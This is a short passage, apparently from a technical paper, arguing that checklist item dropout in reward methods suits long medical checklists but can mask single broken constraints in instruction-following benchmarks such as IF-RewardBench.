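Neither version has a published test on explicit constraints, and both may work less well there. The medical checklists average about 30 items, many of them generic, while instructions in IF-RewardBench average 5.4 constraints. With five items and a minimum of three, dropout can remove at most two. If it removes the word limit, an answer that is too long is not penalized at that step. When two answers differ on only one of the five constraints, removing two items at random makes them tie 40 percent of the time. In medicine, the method is meant to weaken the effect of any single item, but in instruction following, a single broken constraint is often the fault that training should correct.
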